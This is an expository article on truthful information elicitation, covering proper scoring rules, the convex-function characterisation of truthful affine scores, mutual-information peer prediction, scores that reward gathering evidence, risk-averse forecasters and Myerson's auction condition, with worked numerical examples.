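# When honest reporting pays: convex and information-theoretic conditions for truthful elicitation

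## What it means for a payment rule to make honest reporting optimal

Information elicitation is a field between economics and computer science that studies how to pay people to report what they know. A payer wants a judgement it cannot make for itself, such as the chance of rain tomorrow or the quality of an essay. An evaluator can make that judgement. She may be a forecaster, a grader, a reviewer, or a language model that a developer uses as a judge. The payer cannot observe what she thinks and controls only the payment. A mechanism is a rule that determines payments, and sometimes decisions, from reports and any observable outcomes. The question is which mechanisms make it optimal for the evaluator to report what she thinks.

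Paying people for agreement can reward false reports. Suppose a school pays two graders a dollar each whenever they give the same essay the same verdict. One of them reads an essay by a pupil with a long record of good work and finds it bad. Because she knows the pupil's record, she still thinks the other grader will say "good" with probability 0.8. Her expected payment is 20 cents if she reports honestly and 80 cents if she lies. The rule therefore discourages graders from reporting surprising verdicts, which the school is least able to predict without them.

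Paying a forecaster according to the probability she gave the actual outcome can encourage her to overstate her confidence. Suppose she states a probability *q* of rain and receives *q* dollars if it rains and 1 − *q* dollars if it stays dry. If she believes rain has probability 0.7, her expected payment is 0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*) = 0.3 + 0.4*q* dollars. This increases with *q*, so she does best by claiming that rain is certain, which gives her an expected 70 cents instead of the 58 cents she would expect from an honest report. If she is instead scored by the logarithm of the probability she gave the actual outcome, her expected score is 0.7 ln *q* + 0.3 ln(1 − *q*), which is highest at *q* = 0.7. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a scoring rule proper if a forecaster maximises her expected score by issuing the forecast she believes,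 and strictly proper if no other forecast does as well.

### Agents, signals and strategies

An agent is anyone who sends a report and receives a payment. Her type is what she privately knows, such as her belief about tomorrow's weather or how much she values a good. When she judges items one at a time, researchers instead use the term "signal" for her private observation about an item, such as "good" or "bad". Her report is what she sends, which may differ from her type or signal.

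An agent's strategy determines what she reports for each signal she might receive. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, define it as a map from signals to probability distributions over reports, so choosing a report by coin toss counts as a strategy. With two possible signals and two possible reports, a strategy is a two-by-two table of probabilities with one row per signal, and each row adds up to one. Honest reporting puts ones on the diagonal. Always reporting "good" puts ones down a single column. Swapping the labels, so that every "good" becomes "bad" and the reverse, puts ones off the diagonal. This is a permutation strategy, and it causes a problem discussed below.

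Throughout, "optimal" means optimal in expectation, given the agent's own beliefs. A grader who reports her sincere but mistaken view is therefore honest, and making her accurate is a separate problem. The basic theory also assumes that she cares only about the expected payment. Kong and Schoenebeck mention people who lie because they would lose privacy or some later benefit by telling the truth, and a payment rule has to outweigh such motives before any of its guarantees apply.

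### Answers the payer can check and answers nobody can

Someone who pays a forecaster to predict tomorrow's rain has a great advantage, because they can wait to see whether it rains and then base the payment on the outcome. *Recent Trends in Information Elicitation*, a survey by Frongillo and Waggoner, treats this as the original problem, with one agent, one prediction and one observed outcome.

The payer does not need to see the truth. Chambers, Healy and Lambert (2023) study an unmonitored analyst who could manipulate the statistical study he delivers. The payer can base the payment on the analyst's report and on trusted data from an independent source, which may be only statistically related to the truth. Data that are better for estimating a quantity are also better for paying the analyst, though the converse does not hold. It matters here that the analyst does not control the independent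 data and that no one chooses them strategically.

Often the payer cannot check a report against the true answer. Kong and Schoenebeck give the example of a survey that asks people whether they have been involved in a crime. No later event reveals the answer, and some questions, such as whether a restaurant is pleasant, may have no objective answer. The payer can then only compare one agent's report with another's, an approach known as peer prediction, but the other agent also wants money and can also lie.

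The case where a seller asks a buyer what a painting is worth to her falls between these two. Nobody can check her answer, but it affects whether she buys the painting and at what price, and those consequences can give her a reason to answer honestly, as an observed outcome can in other cases.

### Two raters and three standards of honesty

One small example will serve for the uncheckable case here and later. Two raters look at the same item, and each privately sees it as good or bad. The probabilities of the four combinations are these:

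| | Second rater sees "good" | Second rater sees "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| First rater sees "good" | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| First rater sees "bad" | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Each rater sees "good" half the time. A rater who has seen "good" thinks there is a 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 probability that the other rater also saw "good", and the same holds for "bad".

When a single agent's payment depends only on her report and an observed outcome, honesty is optimal if no other report gives her a higher expected payment. With two raters, each one's expected payment also depends on how the other behaves, so honesty can be optimal in more than one sense.

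The weaker version requires honesty to be a rater's best strategy if the others are honest. Economists call this a Bayes–Nash equilibrium. In the lecture notes *Convexity and incentive design*, Border suggests thinking of nature as dealing each player a hand of cards, and of a strategy as a plan for every hand. If two raters each earn a dollar when their reports match, and the second is honest, the first earns an average of 80 cents by being honest, 50 by always saying "good" and 20 by swapping labels. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium here, unlike in the case of the essay graders, because in this table a "bad" signal makes "bad" the more likely report from the other rater.

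Honest reporting is an equilibrium here, but so is calling every item "good". If both raters do that, they always match and earn the full dollar without looking at any of the items, so neither gains by deviating. Showing that honesty is an equilibrium therefore doesn't establish whether raters will report honestly or settle on the easier, better-paid alternative.

The stronger version is dominant truthfulness, which means that honesty maximises an agent's expected payment whatever strategies the others use. Paying for matches fails this test because, against a partner who always says "good", an honest rater earns 50 cents and one who also always says "good" earns a dollar. A dominantly truthful rule may well still pay the same for every strategy, honest or not, when the partner's reports carry no information. Kong and Schoenebeck therefore define a strict version, in which an agent who believes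 that at least one other is telling the truth earns strictly more by being honest than by using any strategy that is not a permutation.

### Why straight lines lead to convex functions

The mathematics of the lone agent rests on one geometrical fact, which a menu of three contracts is enough to show. A payer offers the forecaster a choice. The first contract pays $10 if tomorrow is dry and nothing if it rains. The second pays $6 in any weather. The third pays $10 for rain and nothing for a dry day. Her expected payment from each contract depends on her belief in rain as follows:

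| Belief in rain | Dry contract | Flat contract | Rain contract | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 10 | 10 |

The expected payment from each contract is a straight line when plotted against belief. A payment is called an affine score if, for each report, its expected value is a linear function of the agent's true type plus a constant. The values in the last column form a curve that is flat at 6 in the middle and rises to 10 on either side. This curve is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points never passes below it. For example, the line connecting the points at beliefs 0.2 and 0.8 stays at 8, while the curve between them falls to 6.

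The maximum of a set of straight lines is always convex. At the belief halfway between two others, the maximum equals the height of whichever line is highest there. Because that line is straight, its height at the halfway point is the average of its heights at the two ends. The maximum at each end is at least as high as the line, so the maximum at the halfway point is no higher than the average of the maxima at the ends. The same argument works for any other point in between, using a weighted average.

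A subgradient is the slope of a line that touches the curve at a point and never rises above it. At belief 0.8 the rain contract is such a line, with slope 10. At the corner, 0.6, any slope from 0 to 10 will do. Write *G*(*t*) for the height of the curve at type *t*, and *d* for a subgradient at another type *t′*. The definition then reads

*G*(*t*) ≥ *G*(*t′*) + *d* · (*t* − *t′*).

When *t* = 0.5 and *t′* = 0.8, the left side of the subgradient inequality is 6 and the right side is 8 + 10 × (−0.3) = 5. Now suppose that, instead of offering the menu, the payer asks the forecaster for her belief and picks the best contract for the belief she states. If she believes 0.5, the left side is her expected payment from reporting 0.5, and the right side is her expected payment from reporting 0.8, which gets her the rain contract. The subgradient inequality is therefore the same as the condition that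 lying does not increase her expected payment.

The payer loses nothing by replacing the menu with a direct question, and Border shows that this holds generally. For any equilibrium of any mechanism, the payer can instead ask the agents for their types and make the equilibrium moves on their behalf. Honest answers are then an equilibrium. This result is called the revelation principle, and it is why the theory can consider only mechanisms that ask agents for their types directly.

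The three contracts make honesty only weakly optimal. Someone who believes 0.5 loses nothing by reporting 0.45, because both reports lead to the flat contract. Border points out that a constant payment also passes the weak test, so a rule can be called "truthful" even if it gives no incentive to be honest. Honesty is strictly optimal only if the curve has no straight segments.

### Information that two reports share

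For raters without an answer key, the useful quantity is how much one report reveals about the other. Shannon mutual information measures this in bits. Before hearing from the first rater, an observer's uncertainty about the second is that of a fair coin, which is one bit. Once the first has said "good", the odds on the second are 80 to 20, and the uncertainty that remains is about 0.72 bits; "bad" leaves the same amount. The two signals therefore share about 0.28 bits. In general one adds up, over all pairs of values,

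Pr[*x*, *y*] · log( Pr[*x*, *y*] / (Pr[*x*] Pr[*y*]) ),

a sum that is zero when the two variables are independent and positive otherwise.

According to the data processing inequality, garbling one variable cannot increase the information it carries about another. If the first rater reports "good" for half of the items she sees as bad, the shared information falls from 0.28 bits to about 0.09. If she reports "good" for every item, it falls to zero, which removes the reward for the collusion that paid so well under the matching rule. Any strategy that uses only her signal, randomized or not, is a garbling, so none can raise the shared information above 0.28 bits.

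The inequality requires that a rater form her report only from her signal, meaning that once her signal is fixed, her report has no further connection with the other rater's. A rater who copies her colleague's answers breaks this condition and can raise the shared information to a full bit. Swapping the labels leaves the shared information at exactly 0.28 bits, because an observer who knows about the swap can undo it.

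### The two frameworks

In *General truthfulness characterizations via convex analysis*, Frongillo and Kash (2021) consider a single agent whose payment is an affine score. They prove that honesty is optimal for her if and only if the payments come from a convex function and a choice of one subgradient for each report.

Kong and Schoenebeck study how to reward several agents for answers that nobody can check. They propose paying each agent the mutual information between her report and another agent's, a scheme they call the Mutual Information Paradigm. They prove that honest reporting is then a dominant strategy if the measure of information obeys the data processing inequality.

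Frongillo and Kash posted a preprint in 2012 and presented a version at the 10th Conference on Web and Internet Economics before the article appeared in *Games and Economic Behavior* in 2021. Kong and Schoenebeck released their first preprint in 2016. Its shorter title did not mention information theory, but its abstract already described the same aim, a mechanism in which truth-telling pays better than the other equilibria. A later version added a treatment of raters who must work to form a view, and a second family of information measures built from scoring rules. The journal version, Kong and Schoenebeck (2019), is in *ACM Transactions on Economics and Computation*.

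The first result is an "if and only if" statement, so whenever an affine score lacks the convex form, some type of agent does better by lying. The second is mainly a sufficient condition, and mechanisms built quite differently might also make honesty dominant.

Kong and Schoenebeck also prove that a mechanism designed without knowledge of the agents' prior beliefs cannot always pay strictly more for honesty than for every permutation of it. (They exclude trivial mechanisms, in which the truthful report does not depend on the signal.) Exchanging "good" and "bad" throughout the two-rater table leaves it unchanged, so a payer who sees only reports cannot tell two honest raters from two who both swap their labels. When the table is less symmetrical, the swapped reports look just like honest reports from some other population, so a rule that paid more for honesty in one population would pay more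 for swapping in the other.

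## A forecaster scored against a known outcome

Two raters can swap "good" and "bad" without losing money because nobody else knows the right answers, but a weather forecaster can't misreport as freely because the payer will see whether it rains. Frongillo and Kash solve her case completely by describing every affine score under which a single agent does best by telling the truth. Their theorem also covers a buyer asked what an item is worth to her, but it is easiest to follow with a forecast.

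### The theorem and its proof

Let *A*(*t′*, *t*) be the expected payment of an agent whose true type is *t* and who reports *t′*. The forecaster's type is her probability of rain. For any given report, her expected payment is a straight line in *t*, as it was for each of the three contracts. Theorem 2.3 of Frongillo and Kash states that *A* is truthful if and only if there are a convex function *G* and, for each report *t′*, a subgradient *d*(*t′*) of *G* at *t′* such that

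*A*(*t′*, *t*) = *G*(*t′*) + *d*(*t′*) · (*t* − *t′*).

The payer chooses a convex curve over the possible beliefs. A report of 0.9 selects a line that touches the curve at 0.9, and the forecaster's expected payment is the height of that line at the probability she actually believes.

Every rule of this form is truthful for the same reason that honesty was optimal with the three contracts. By the subgradient inequality, an agent of type *t* who reports *t′* expects at most *G*(*t*), which is what she expects from reporting honestly.

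The converse starts from any truthful affine score and recovers *G* from it.

1. For each type *t*, let *G*(*t*) be the most that an agent of that type can expect from any report. This makes *G* the maximum of a family of straight lines (or planes, if the type has several components), so it is convex.
2. Because the score is truthful, the honest report achieves the maximum, and *G*(*t*) = *A*(*t*, *t*).
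3. For a fixed report *t′*, the expected payment is affine in *t*. It therefore equals its value at *t′* plus a slope times the distance from *t′*. The value at *t′* is *G*(*t′*) by step 2. Call the slope *d*(*t′*), and the payment has the required form.
4. No report can earn more than the maximum, so *G*(*t′*) + *d*(*t′*) · (*t* − *t′*) ≤ *G*(*t*) for every *t*. That is the definition of a subgradient.

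This assumes that the set of types has no gaps. Suppose instead that the payer knows the forecaster believes either 0.2 or 0.8. Convexity is a condition on the points in between, where *G* has no value yet. Frongillo and Kash therefore extend *G* to the convex hull of the types, which is the set of all their weighted averages. If *m* is an average of types *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on, with weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on, then an affine payment must satisfy

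*A*(*t′*, *m*) = *w*₁*A*(*t′*, *t*₁) + *w*₂*A*(*t′*, *t*₂) + …

Different averages of the types may equal the same *m*, but they all give the same value for a given line at *m*, because the line is an affine function. *G*(*m*) is the greatest height of any line at *m* (strictly, the supremum), and step 4 works with *m* in place of *t*. For example, suppose a report of 0.2 earns $10 if tomorrow is dry and a report of 0.8 earns $10 if it rains. Both lines have height 5 at a belief of 0.5, so *G*(0.5) = 5, even though no forecaster holds that belief.

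In the journal version, Frongillo and Kash concede that the characterisation is "in some sense vacuous". Truthfulness fixes the height of each line at one point and leaves only its slope free, and the condition on the slope is the definition of a subgradient. The theorem is useful because convex analysis already has many results about such functions.

### Quadratic, logarithmic and linear scores

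For a forecast, the payer reads the two payments off the line. Its height at belief 1 is the payment if it rains, and its height at belief 0 is the payment if it stays dry. With more than two outcomes, let *q* be the list of reported probabilities and *d*ₒ(*q*) the component of the subgradient for outcome *o*. The score for that outcome is

*S*(*q*, *o*) = *G*(*q*) + *d*ₒ(*q*) − Σ *q*ᵢ*d*ᵢ(*q*),

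where the sum runs over all outcomes *i*.

This form is much older than the general theorem. *Linear Functions to the Extended Reals* (Waggoner, 2021) traces it to McCarthy, who asserted in 1956 that "any convex function of a set of probabilities may serve" but left out the proof. Savage proved the characterisation in 1971 for scores that are always finite. Gneiting and Raftery later extended it to general probability spaces and to scores that can be minus infinity. The proof above follows theirs and adapts the step for types with gaps from Archer and Kleinberg's work on mechanisms.

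Taking *G*(*q*) = Σ *q*ᵢ² gives *d*ₒ(*q*) = 2*q*ₒ, and the formula yields the quadratic score 2*q*ₒ − Σ *q*ᵢ². Taking *G*(*q*) = Σ *q*ᵢ ln *q*ᵢ, the negative of Shannon's entropy, yields the logarithmic score ln *q*ₒ. The linear score, already shown to reward exaggeration, simply pays *q*ₒ. A forecaster who believes that rain has probability 0.7 expects the following from each:

| Reported probability of rain | Quadratic | Logarithmic | Linear |
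|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.693 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | −0.611 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | −0.765 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.40 | −∞ | 0.70 |

For example, the entry for the quadratic score and a report of 0.9 comes from the touching line at 0.9, where the curve has height 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82 and slope 1.6. The payment for rain is the line's height at belief 1, which is 0.82 + 1.6 × 0.1 = 0.98. The payment for a dry day is its height at belief 0, which is 0.82 − 1.6 × 0.9 = −0.62. If her true belief is 0.7, her expected payment is 0.7 × 0.98 − 0.3 × 0.62 = 0.50, which is 0.08 less than she would expect from reporting 0.7.

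The linear and quadratic scores give an honest forecaster the same expected payment, Σ *q*ᵢ², which is convex. But the line that the linear score assigns to a report of 0.9 has slope 0.8, half the slope it needs to be tangent to the curve of honest payments, so it crosses the curve. At a belief of 0.7, the line is at 0.66 and the curve is at 0.58, and the forecaster expects to gain the difference by reporting 0.9. A payer who checked only that the expected honest payment is convex would miss this.

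### What a false report costs

Under a truthful score, an agent of type *t* who reports *t′* gives up

*G*(*t*) − *G*(*t′*) − *d*(*t′*) · (*t* − *t′*).

This is the gap at *t* between the curve and the line that touches it at *t′*, called the Bregman divergence of *G*. It is never negative, and if *G* is strictly convex, it is zero only for the honest report.

For the quadratic score with two outcomes, the divergence is twice the squared error in the reported probability, so a forecaster who believes 0.7 loses 0.08 in expected score whether she reports 0.5 or 0.9. For the logarithmic score, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. This divergence is not symmetrical. Reporting 0.5 lowers her expected score by 0.082, while reporting 0.9 lowers it by 0.154. A payer who fears overconfidence more than excessive caution therefore has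 a reason to prefer the logarithmic score.

The formula also shows that a strict incentive can be weak. Under the quadratic score, a forecaster who rounds 0.71 to 0.7 lowers her expected score by 0.0002, which is a fiftieth of a cent if the score is paid in dollars.

### Ruling out some beliefs

A payer often knows that only some beliefs are possible, for instance that the forecaster's uncertainty about a temperature follows a bell curve. Such families of distributions are usually not convex, because an average of two bell curves need not be a bell curve. Knowing the family might give the payer more freedom in setting payments, since he no longer has to deter lies by people who hold the excluded beliefs.

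Frongillo and Kash prove that he does not. Because the function *G* extends to the convex hull, any score that is proper for the possible beliefs extends to one that is proper for all their mixtures as well. As long as the hull stays the same, excluding beliefs inside it yields no new scoring rules. Their example is a population whose probabilities come only in steps of 0.01. The hull of those values is the whole range from 0 to 1, so the available scores are the ones already available for that range. If people hold finer beliefs and the payer merely restricts the reports to such steps, they will pick a nearby value. (The journal version notes an exception. If the permitted reports are the irrational numbers, someone who believes exactly one half has no best report, because she can always move a little closer.)

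Convexity also limits whom a payer can attract. Suppose he wants informed experts to take part and uninformed ones to stay away. In Frongillo and Kash's version of this problem, he needs a convex *G* that is high at every belief an informed expert might hold and low at the belief of someone who knows nothing. If the informed believe 0.2 or 0.8 and the uninformed believe 0.5, he can charge 60 cents to enter and pay $1 for correctly predicting the outcome. The informed then expect to gain 20 cents and the uninformed to lose 10. But if the informed expert believed 0.5 and the uninformed believed 0.2 or 0.8, no proper score could attract her and repel both uninformed groups, because convexity would keep her expected payment no higher than the average of theirs.

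### Small lies and infinite penalties

If the possible beliefs form a convex set, the payer only needs to check that small lies don't raise a forecaster's expected score. Frongillo and Kash call a score weakly locally truthful if every belief p has a neighbourhood such that, for any belief q in it, a forecaster who believes p can't expect to gain by reporting q, and one who believes q can't expect to gain by reporting p. They adapt an argument by Carroll to show that this condition is equivalent to full truthfulness.

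Any two distant beliefs can be connected by a straight path, with enough intermediate beliefs along it that each is in the neighbourhood of the next. A forecaster who holds either of two adjacent beliefs doesn't gain by reporting the other. Adding these two conditions shows that the slope *d*, measured along the path, never falls from one belief to the next. Over each step, *G* therefore rises by at least as much as the line from the starting belief does. Adding up the steps gives the subgradient inequality between the two ends, so reporting the distant belief is unprofitable too. The linear score fails the local test because a forecaster who believes 0.7 gains 0.004 by reporting 0.71.

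The path has to stay inside the set of possible beliefs. If only 0.2 and 0.8 are possible, neither has a nearby belief to compare it with, so every score passes the local test, including one that rewards lying.

The logarithmic score raises a different difficulty because a forecaster who gives rain no chance receives minus infinity if it rains. Waggoner notes that Savage deliberately excluded this score from his theorem. As the belief *p* approaches 1, the slope of *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*) grows without limit, so no line with a finite slope touches the curve at 1 and stays below it. The line would have to be vertical, which ordinary linear functions cannot describe, and a careless treatment soon produces meaningless sums such as infinity minus infinity.

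Waggoner solves this by allowing linear functions to take infinite values, provided they obey the usual rules of scaling and addition wherever the sum is defined. He proves that, with these functions as subgradients and finitely many outcomes, every convex function that is finite on the whole set of probability distributions gives at least one score. Every score it gives is proper, and strictly proper exactly when the function is strictly convex on that set. If the payer limits reports to a smaller set, some choices of subgradient can produce scores of plus infinity, and the function must also satisfy a smoothness condition. A score of plus infinity is useless as a payment even in theory, because everyone who assigns the outcome a positive probability would make the report that earns it.

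Some of the scores this allows look unlike the familiar ones. Waggoner describes a rule that gives a forecaster one point for every outcome she declares impossible and minus infinity if one of those outcomes happens. The rule is proper but not strictly proper. Its *G* is zero for any belief that leaves every outcome possible and jumps upward at the boundary.

The logarithmic score has no lower bound, so anyone who pays it in practice must limit the loss. But simply putting a floor on the score can make it profitable to report that an unlikely event is impossible. Suppose the floor is −3. A forecaster who believes that rain has probability 0.05 expects about −0.20 if she reports honestly. If she reports zero, she loses 3 with probability 0.05 and nothing otherwise, so she expects −0.15.

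### Choosing the curve to pay for evidence

The payer can choose any convex function under the theorem. If the forecaster already knows everything she is going to know, the choice affects little except how much different mistakes reduce her payment. The choice matters far more if she first has to work to gather information.

Suppose she can either report her prior belief or study the satellite images and then report a revised belief, her posterior. Without the images she expects *G*(prior). With them she expects the average of *G* over the posteriors she might reach, so studying them is worth

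E[*G*(posterior)] − *G*(prior).

This is never negative, because the posteriors average to the prior and *G* is convex. It also equals the expected Bregman divergence between the posterior and the prior, which is what she would lose by looking at the images and then reporting as if she had not. (The same quantity, with another rater's report in place of the weather, is the Bregman mutual information used for items with no answer key.)

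Suppose the forecaster's prior probability of rain is 0.5, and the images move it to 0.8 or 0.2 with equal probability. Payments must lie between 0 and 1 dollar, because otherwise the payer could make the incentive as large as he liked by scaling them up. The Brier form of the quadratic score pays 1 − (*q* − *x*)² dollars, where *q* is her reported probability of rain and *x* is 1 if it rains and 0 if not. This equals the quadratic score above after adding one and halving the result. If she reports honestly, she expects 75 cents at a belief of 0.5 and 84 cents at 0.8 or 0.2, so the images raise her expected payment by 9 cents.

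Now let *G*(*p*) = max(*p*, 1 − *p*), a V-shaped curve with its tip at 0.5. The corresponding rule pays a dollar if the outcome she called more likely happens and nothing otherwise. She expects 50 cents without the images and 80 cents with them, so the reward for looking is 30 cents, up from 9 under the Brier form. The payer also spends slightly less on an informed forecaster. The Brier form gives her much less incentive to look because it pays 75 cents even if she hasn't seen the images.

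The payer gives up strictness. A forecaster who believes 0.8 earns the same whether she reports 0.6, 0.8 or 1, so the rule gives her a reason to get the direction right and none to state the number. (If 0.2 and 0.8 really were the only possible posteriors and reports, honesty would be strictly optimal, because there would be no other number on the same side to state.)

Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, look for the proper score that maximises this reward when payments lie between 0 and 1 and the forecaster either makes the effort or does not. For a single quantity, they find that the best *G* is always a V with its tip at the prior mean. This is because straight lines from the value of any convex *G* at the prior mean to its values at the two ends form a V that is at least as high as *G* at every posterior and equal to it at the prior. The V therefore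 rewards evidence at least as well as *G* does, and it respects the limits on payments.

The reward for gathering evidence depends on where the V has its tip. Suppose the prior is 0.8 and the evidence moves it to 0.9 or 0.7. A V with its tip at 0.5 gives no reward for the evidence, because the forecaster names rain in either case. The optimal rule offers two bets between which an uninformed forecaster is indifferent. She can take 25 cents if it rains or a dollar if it stays dry, and each is worth 20 cents at a belief of 0.8. After the evidence, she expects 22.5 cents from the rain bet at a belief of 0.9, or 30 cents from the dry bet at a belief of 0.7. Her average gain is 6.25 cents, compared with 1 cent under the Brier form. The payer needs to know the prior mean to set up these bets, but not how informative the evidence is likely to be.

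Li and colleagues also show that if the best possible reward is *c*, the quadratic score guarantees *c*² and in the worst case gives no more. The satellite image example is one of these worst cases, since the best possible reward is 0.30 and the quadratic score gives 0.30² = 0.09. The quadratic score gives a smaller fraction of the best reward as the evidence gets weaker. For images that move the forecaster only from 0.5 to 0.51 or 0.49, the V-shaped rule offers 1 cent and the quadratic score offers a hundredth of a cent.

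The comparison is a little unfair to the quadratic score, which does not depend on the prior. Li and colleagues prove that no single score chosen without knowing the prior can guarantee more than 32*c*², so the quadratic score is within a constant factor of the best such score. A factor of 32 leaves plenty of room for improvement, but the result shows that much of the V's advantage comes from knowing where to put its tip.

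They regard the loss of strictness as unimportant because the payer can restore it by mixing in a very small amount of a strictly proper score. This is mathematically correct, but the added incentive for accuracy can be very weak. In the example with the images, a mixture of 95% V and 5% Brier lowers the reward for looking only from 30 cents to about 29, but a forecaster who believes 0.8 and reports 0.6 gives up just a fifth of a cent. The mixture therefore does little for a payer who needs the actual probability and not just which side of the prior it falls on.

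### Several questions and other kinds of effort

Li and colleagues came to the problem through peer grading, in which students review each other's work and the teaching staff supply marks for scoring the reviews. They show that scoring a reviewer's forecast on each element of a rubric and averaging the scores, though the natural approach, can reward effort poorly. Suppose there are ten elements, each as likely to pass as to fail, and a careful reading reveals each mark independently with probability 0.1. If the dollar-or-nothing rule is applied to every element and the results are averaged, the reviewer gains 5 cents from reading. If she can instead choose, after reading, a single element to be scored on, she gains about 33 cents, because she has a 65% chance of learning at least one mark.

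This result depends heavily on the assumption that effort is all or nothing. A reviewer who could examine the elements one at a time would stop as soon as she was sure of one. A follow-up by Hartline and colleagues lets her choose her effort on each element and proposes a rule that requires several correct predictions instead of one.

The best scoring rule depends on how the forecaster's effort is modeled. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) credits Osband (1989) with the first study of scoring rules as a way to motivate a forecaster to learn more. In Osband's model, the forecaster can reduce the variance of her forecast, and the optimal rule is quadratic. *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* (2023) considers a forecaster who learns over time and finds that in some settings the rule that induces the most effort is not V-shaped. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* itself allows infinitely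 many levels of effort.

The payer may also not know what the forecaster can find out. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) assumes that he wants to do as well as possible against the least favourable kind of evidence, as a teacher might when students differ in what they can notice. The quadratic and logarithmic scores are then optimal in different scenarios, which partly explains why they have worked well. *Provably Efficient Algorithm for Best Scoring Rule Identification* (2025) studies a payer who searches for the best score over repeated rounds. The revelation principle lets him search only proper scores without missing a better one.

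### Forecasters who dislike risk

All of this assumes that the forecaster cares only about her average payment. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) gives a simple case in which that assumption fails. An analyst believes that a project will succeed with probability 0.75, and an investor pays her 100 times the Brier form. If she is honest, she receives 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, an average of 81.25. If she reports 0.5, she receives 75 for certain. A sufficiently cautious analyst prefers the certain 75 and reports 0.5, so the investor learns nothing from her.

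A payer who knows how much the forecaster dislikes risk can correct for it. Her expected utility is linear in her beliefs even though her utility is not linear in money, so the convexity theorem still applies to utilities. The payer chooses a proper score, treats it as an amount of utility, and pays the sum that gives her that much utility. Liu and Saona work this out for an agent whose utility from *z* dollars is −e^(−θ*z*), where a larger θ means a stronger dislike of risk. The best rule for rewarding research again has two straight pieces that meet at the prior, and their slopes depend only on the prior and θ.

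Risk aversion does not always weaken the motive to investigate. In one of Liu and Saona's examples, research moves an analyst's belief from 0.5 to either 0.75 or 0.25, and she earns a dollar for naming the right outcome. If she is risk-neutral, she would pay up to 25 cents for the research. With risk aversion of θ = ln 2, she would pay about 26 cents, because guessing without the research is also risky. The amount falls to zero as θ grows without limit.

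Usually the payer does not know θ. Liu and Saona find that very few rules remain proper for every degree of risk aversion. Apart from some leeway for reports of complete certainty, these rules either ignore the report or pay one fixed amount if the outcome she called more likely happens and a lower fixed amount if it does not. The V with its tip at 0.5 therefore remains proper, but the V with its tip at a prior of 0.8 does not, because a cautious forecaster whose belief is slightly below 0.8 would still choose the safer bet, which pays 25 cents for rain. So when the prior is far from one half, the rule that is immune to risk aversion may give no reward for evidence.

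Instead of paying 84 cents for a score of 0.84, the payer can give the forecaster an 84% chance of winning a dollar. She then receives either a dollar or nothing, so if she prefers more money to less, she wants the highest chance of winning, whatever her attitude to risk. Liu and Saona cite Lambert for the result that such lotteries can elicit exact probabilities, whereas fixed payments for each outcome generally reveal only which outcome she thinks is more likely.

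### Outside stakes and missing outcomes

A forecaster with something else to gain from her report is harder to keep honest. Suppose she also sells umbrellas, and each percentage point she adds to the published probability of rain earns her another 0.4 cents. She receives the quadratic score 2*q*ₒ − Σ *q*ᵢ² in dollars and believes that rain has probability 0.7. Her best report is now 0.8, which costs her 2 cents in expected score but earns her 4 cents in sales. If the payer multiplies the score by ten, her best report falls to 0.71. No multiple brings it back to exactly 0.7, because with a smooth curve the cost of a lie grows with the square of its size while the gain grows in proportion to it, so a small enough lie always earns her more than it costs.

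Under the V-shaped rule, by contrast, naming the wrong side costs her 60 cents if she believes 0.8, so a small outside stake will not make her do it. But she can raise her report from 0.8 to 1 at no cost, and any stake, however small, will make her do so. A payer who expects outside pressure can therefore trust the direction of her forecast but not the number itself.

Finally, the payer needs an outcome that he can observe and that the forecaster cannot influence. If she is predicting whether her own project will fail, even a strictly proper score can give her a motive to make it fail. Under the quadratic score, for example, she earns more by predicting a failure she has made certain than by honestly forecasting an uncertain one. The outcome must also arrive in time for someone to pay her, which rules out a forecast of the climate in a century even though it meets the theorem's other conditions.

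## A buyer asked what a good is worth to her

When a seller asks a buyer what a painting is worth to her, the theorem for forecasts determines which prices make an honest answer her best choice.

Frongillo and Kash describe such a mechanism by two functions of the buyer's report. The allocation rule *f* determines what she gets, and the payment rule *p* determines what she pays. For a single good, let *f*(*t′*) be the probability that she gets it if she reports a value of *t′* dollars. If her true value is *t*, her expected surplus is

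*t f*(*t′*) − *p*(*t′*).

For any given report *t′*, the buyer's surplus is a straight line in her value *t* with slope *f*(*t′*), so it is an affine score. *G*(*t*) is the surplus of an honest buyer, and its subgradient is the allocation. Frongillo and Kash note in an early version of their paper that the only difference from forecasts is that the slopes must be allocations the seller can carry out. Here the slopes are probabilities, so when the buyer's value rises by a dollar, *G* never falls and rises by at most a dollar.

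### Myerson's condition

Myerson showed in 1981 which allocation rules the seller can make truthful by choosing suitable payments. Take two values, *s* < *t*. Honesty is optimal for both buyers only if

*t f*(*t*) − *p*(*t*) ≥ *t f*(*s*) − *p*(*s*) and *s f*(*s*) − *p*(*s*) ≥ *s f*(*t*) − *p*(*t*).

Adding the two inequalities cancels the payments and leaves (*t* − *s*)(*f*(*t*) − *f*(*s*)) ≥ 0, so the allocation cannot decrease as the buyer's value rises.

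This condition is also sufficient, because on a line any function that never decreases is a subgradient of some convex function. That convex function is the integral of its slopes, so *G*(*t*) = *G*(0) + ∫₀ᵗ *f*(*s*) d*s*. Since *G*(*t*) is also *t f*(*t*) − *p*(*t*), the payment must be

*p*(*t*) = *t f*(*t*) − ∫₀ᵗ *f*(*s*) d*s* + *p*₀,

where *p*₀ is what a buyer with a value of zero pays.

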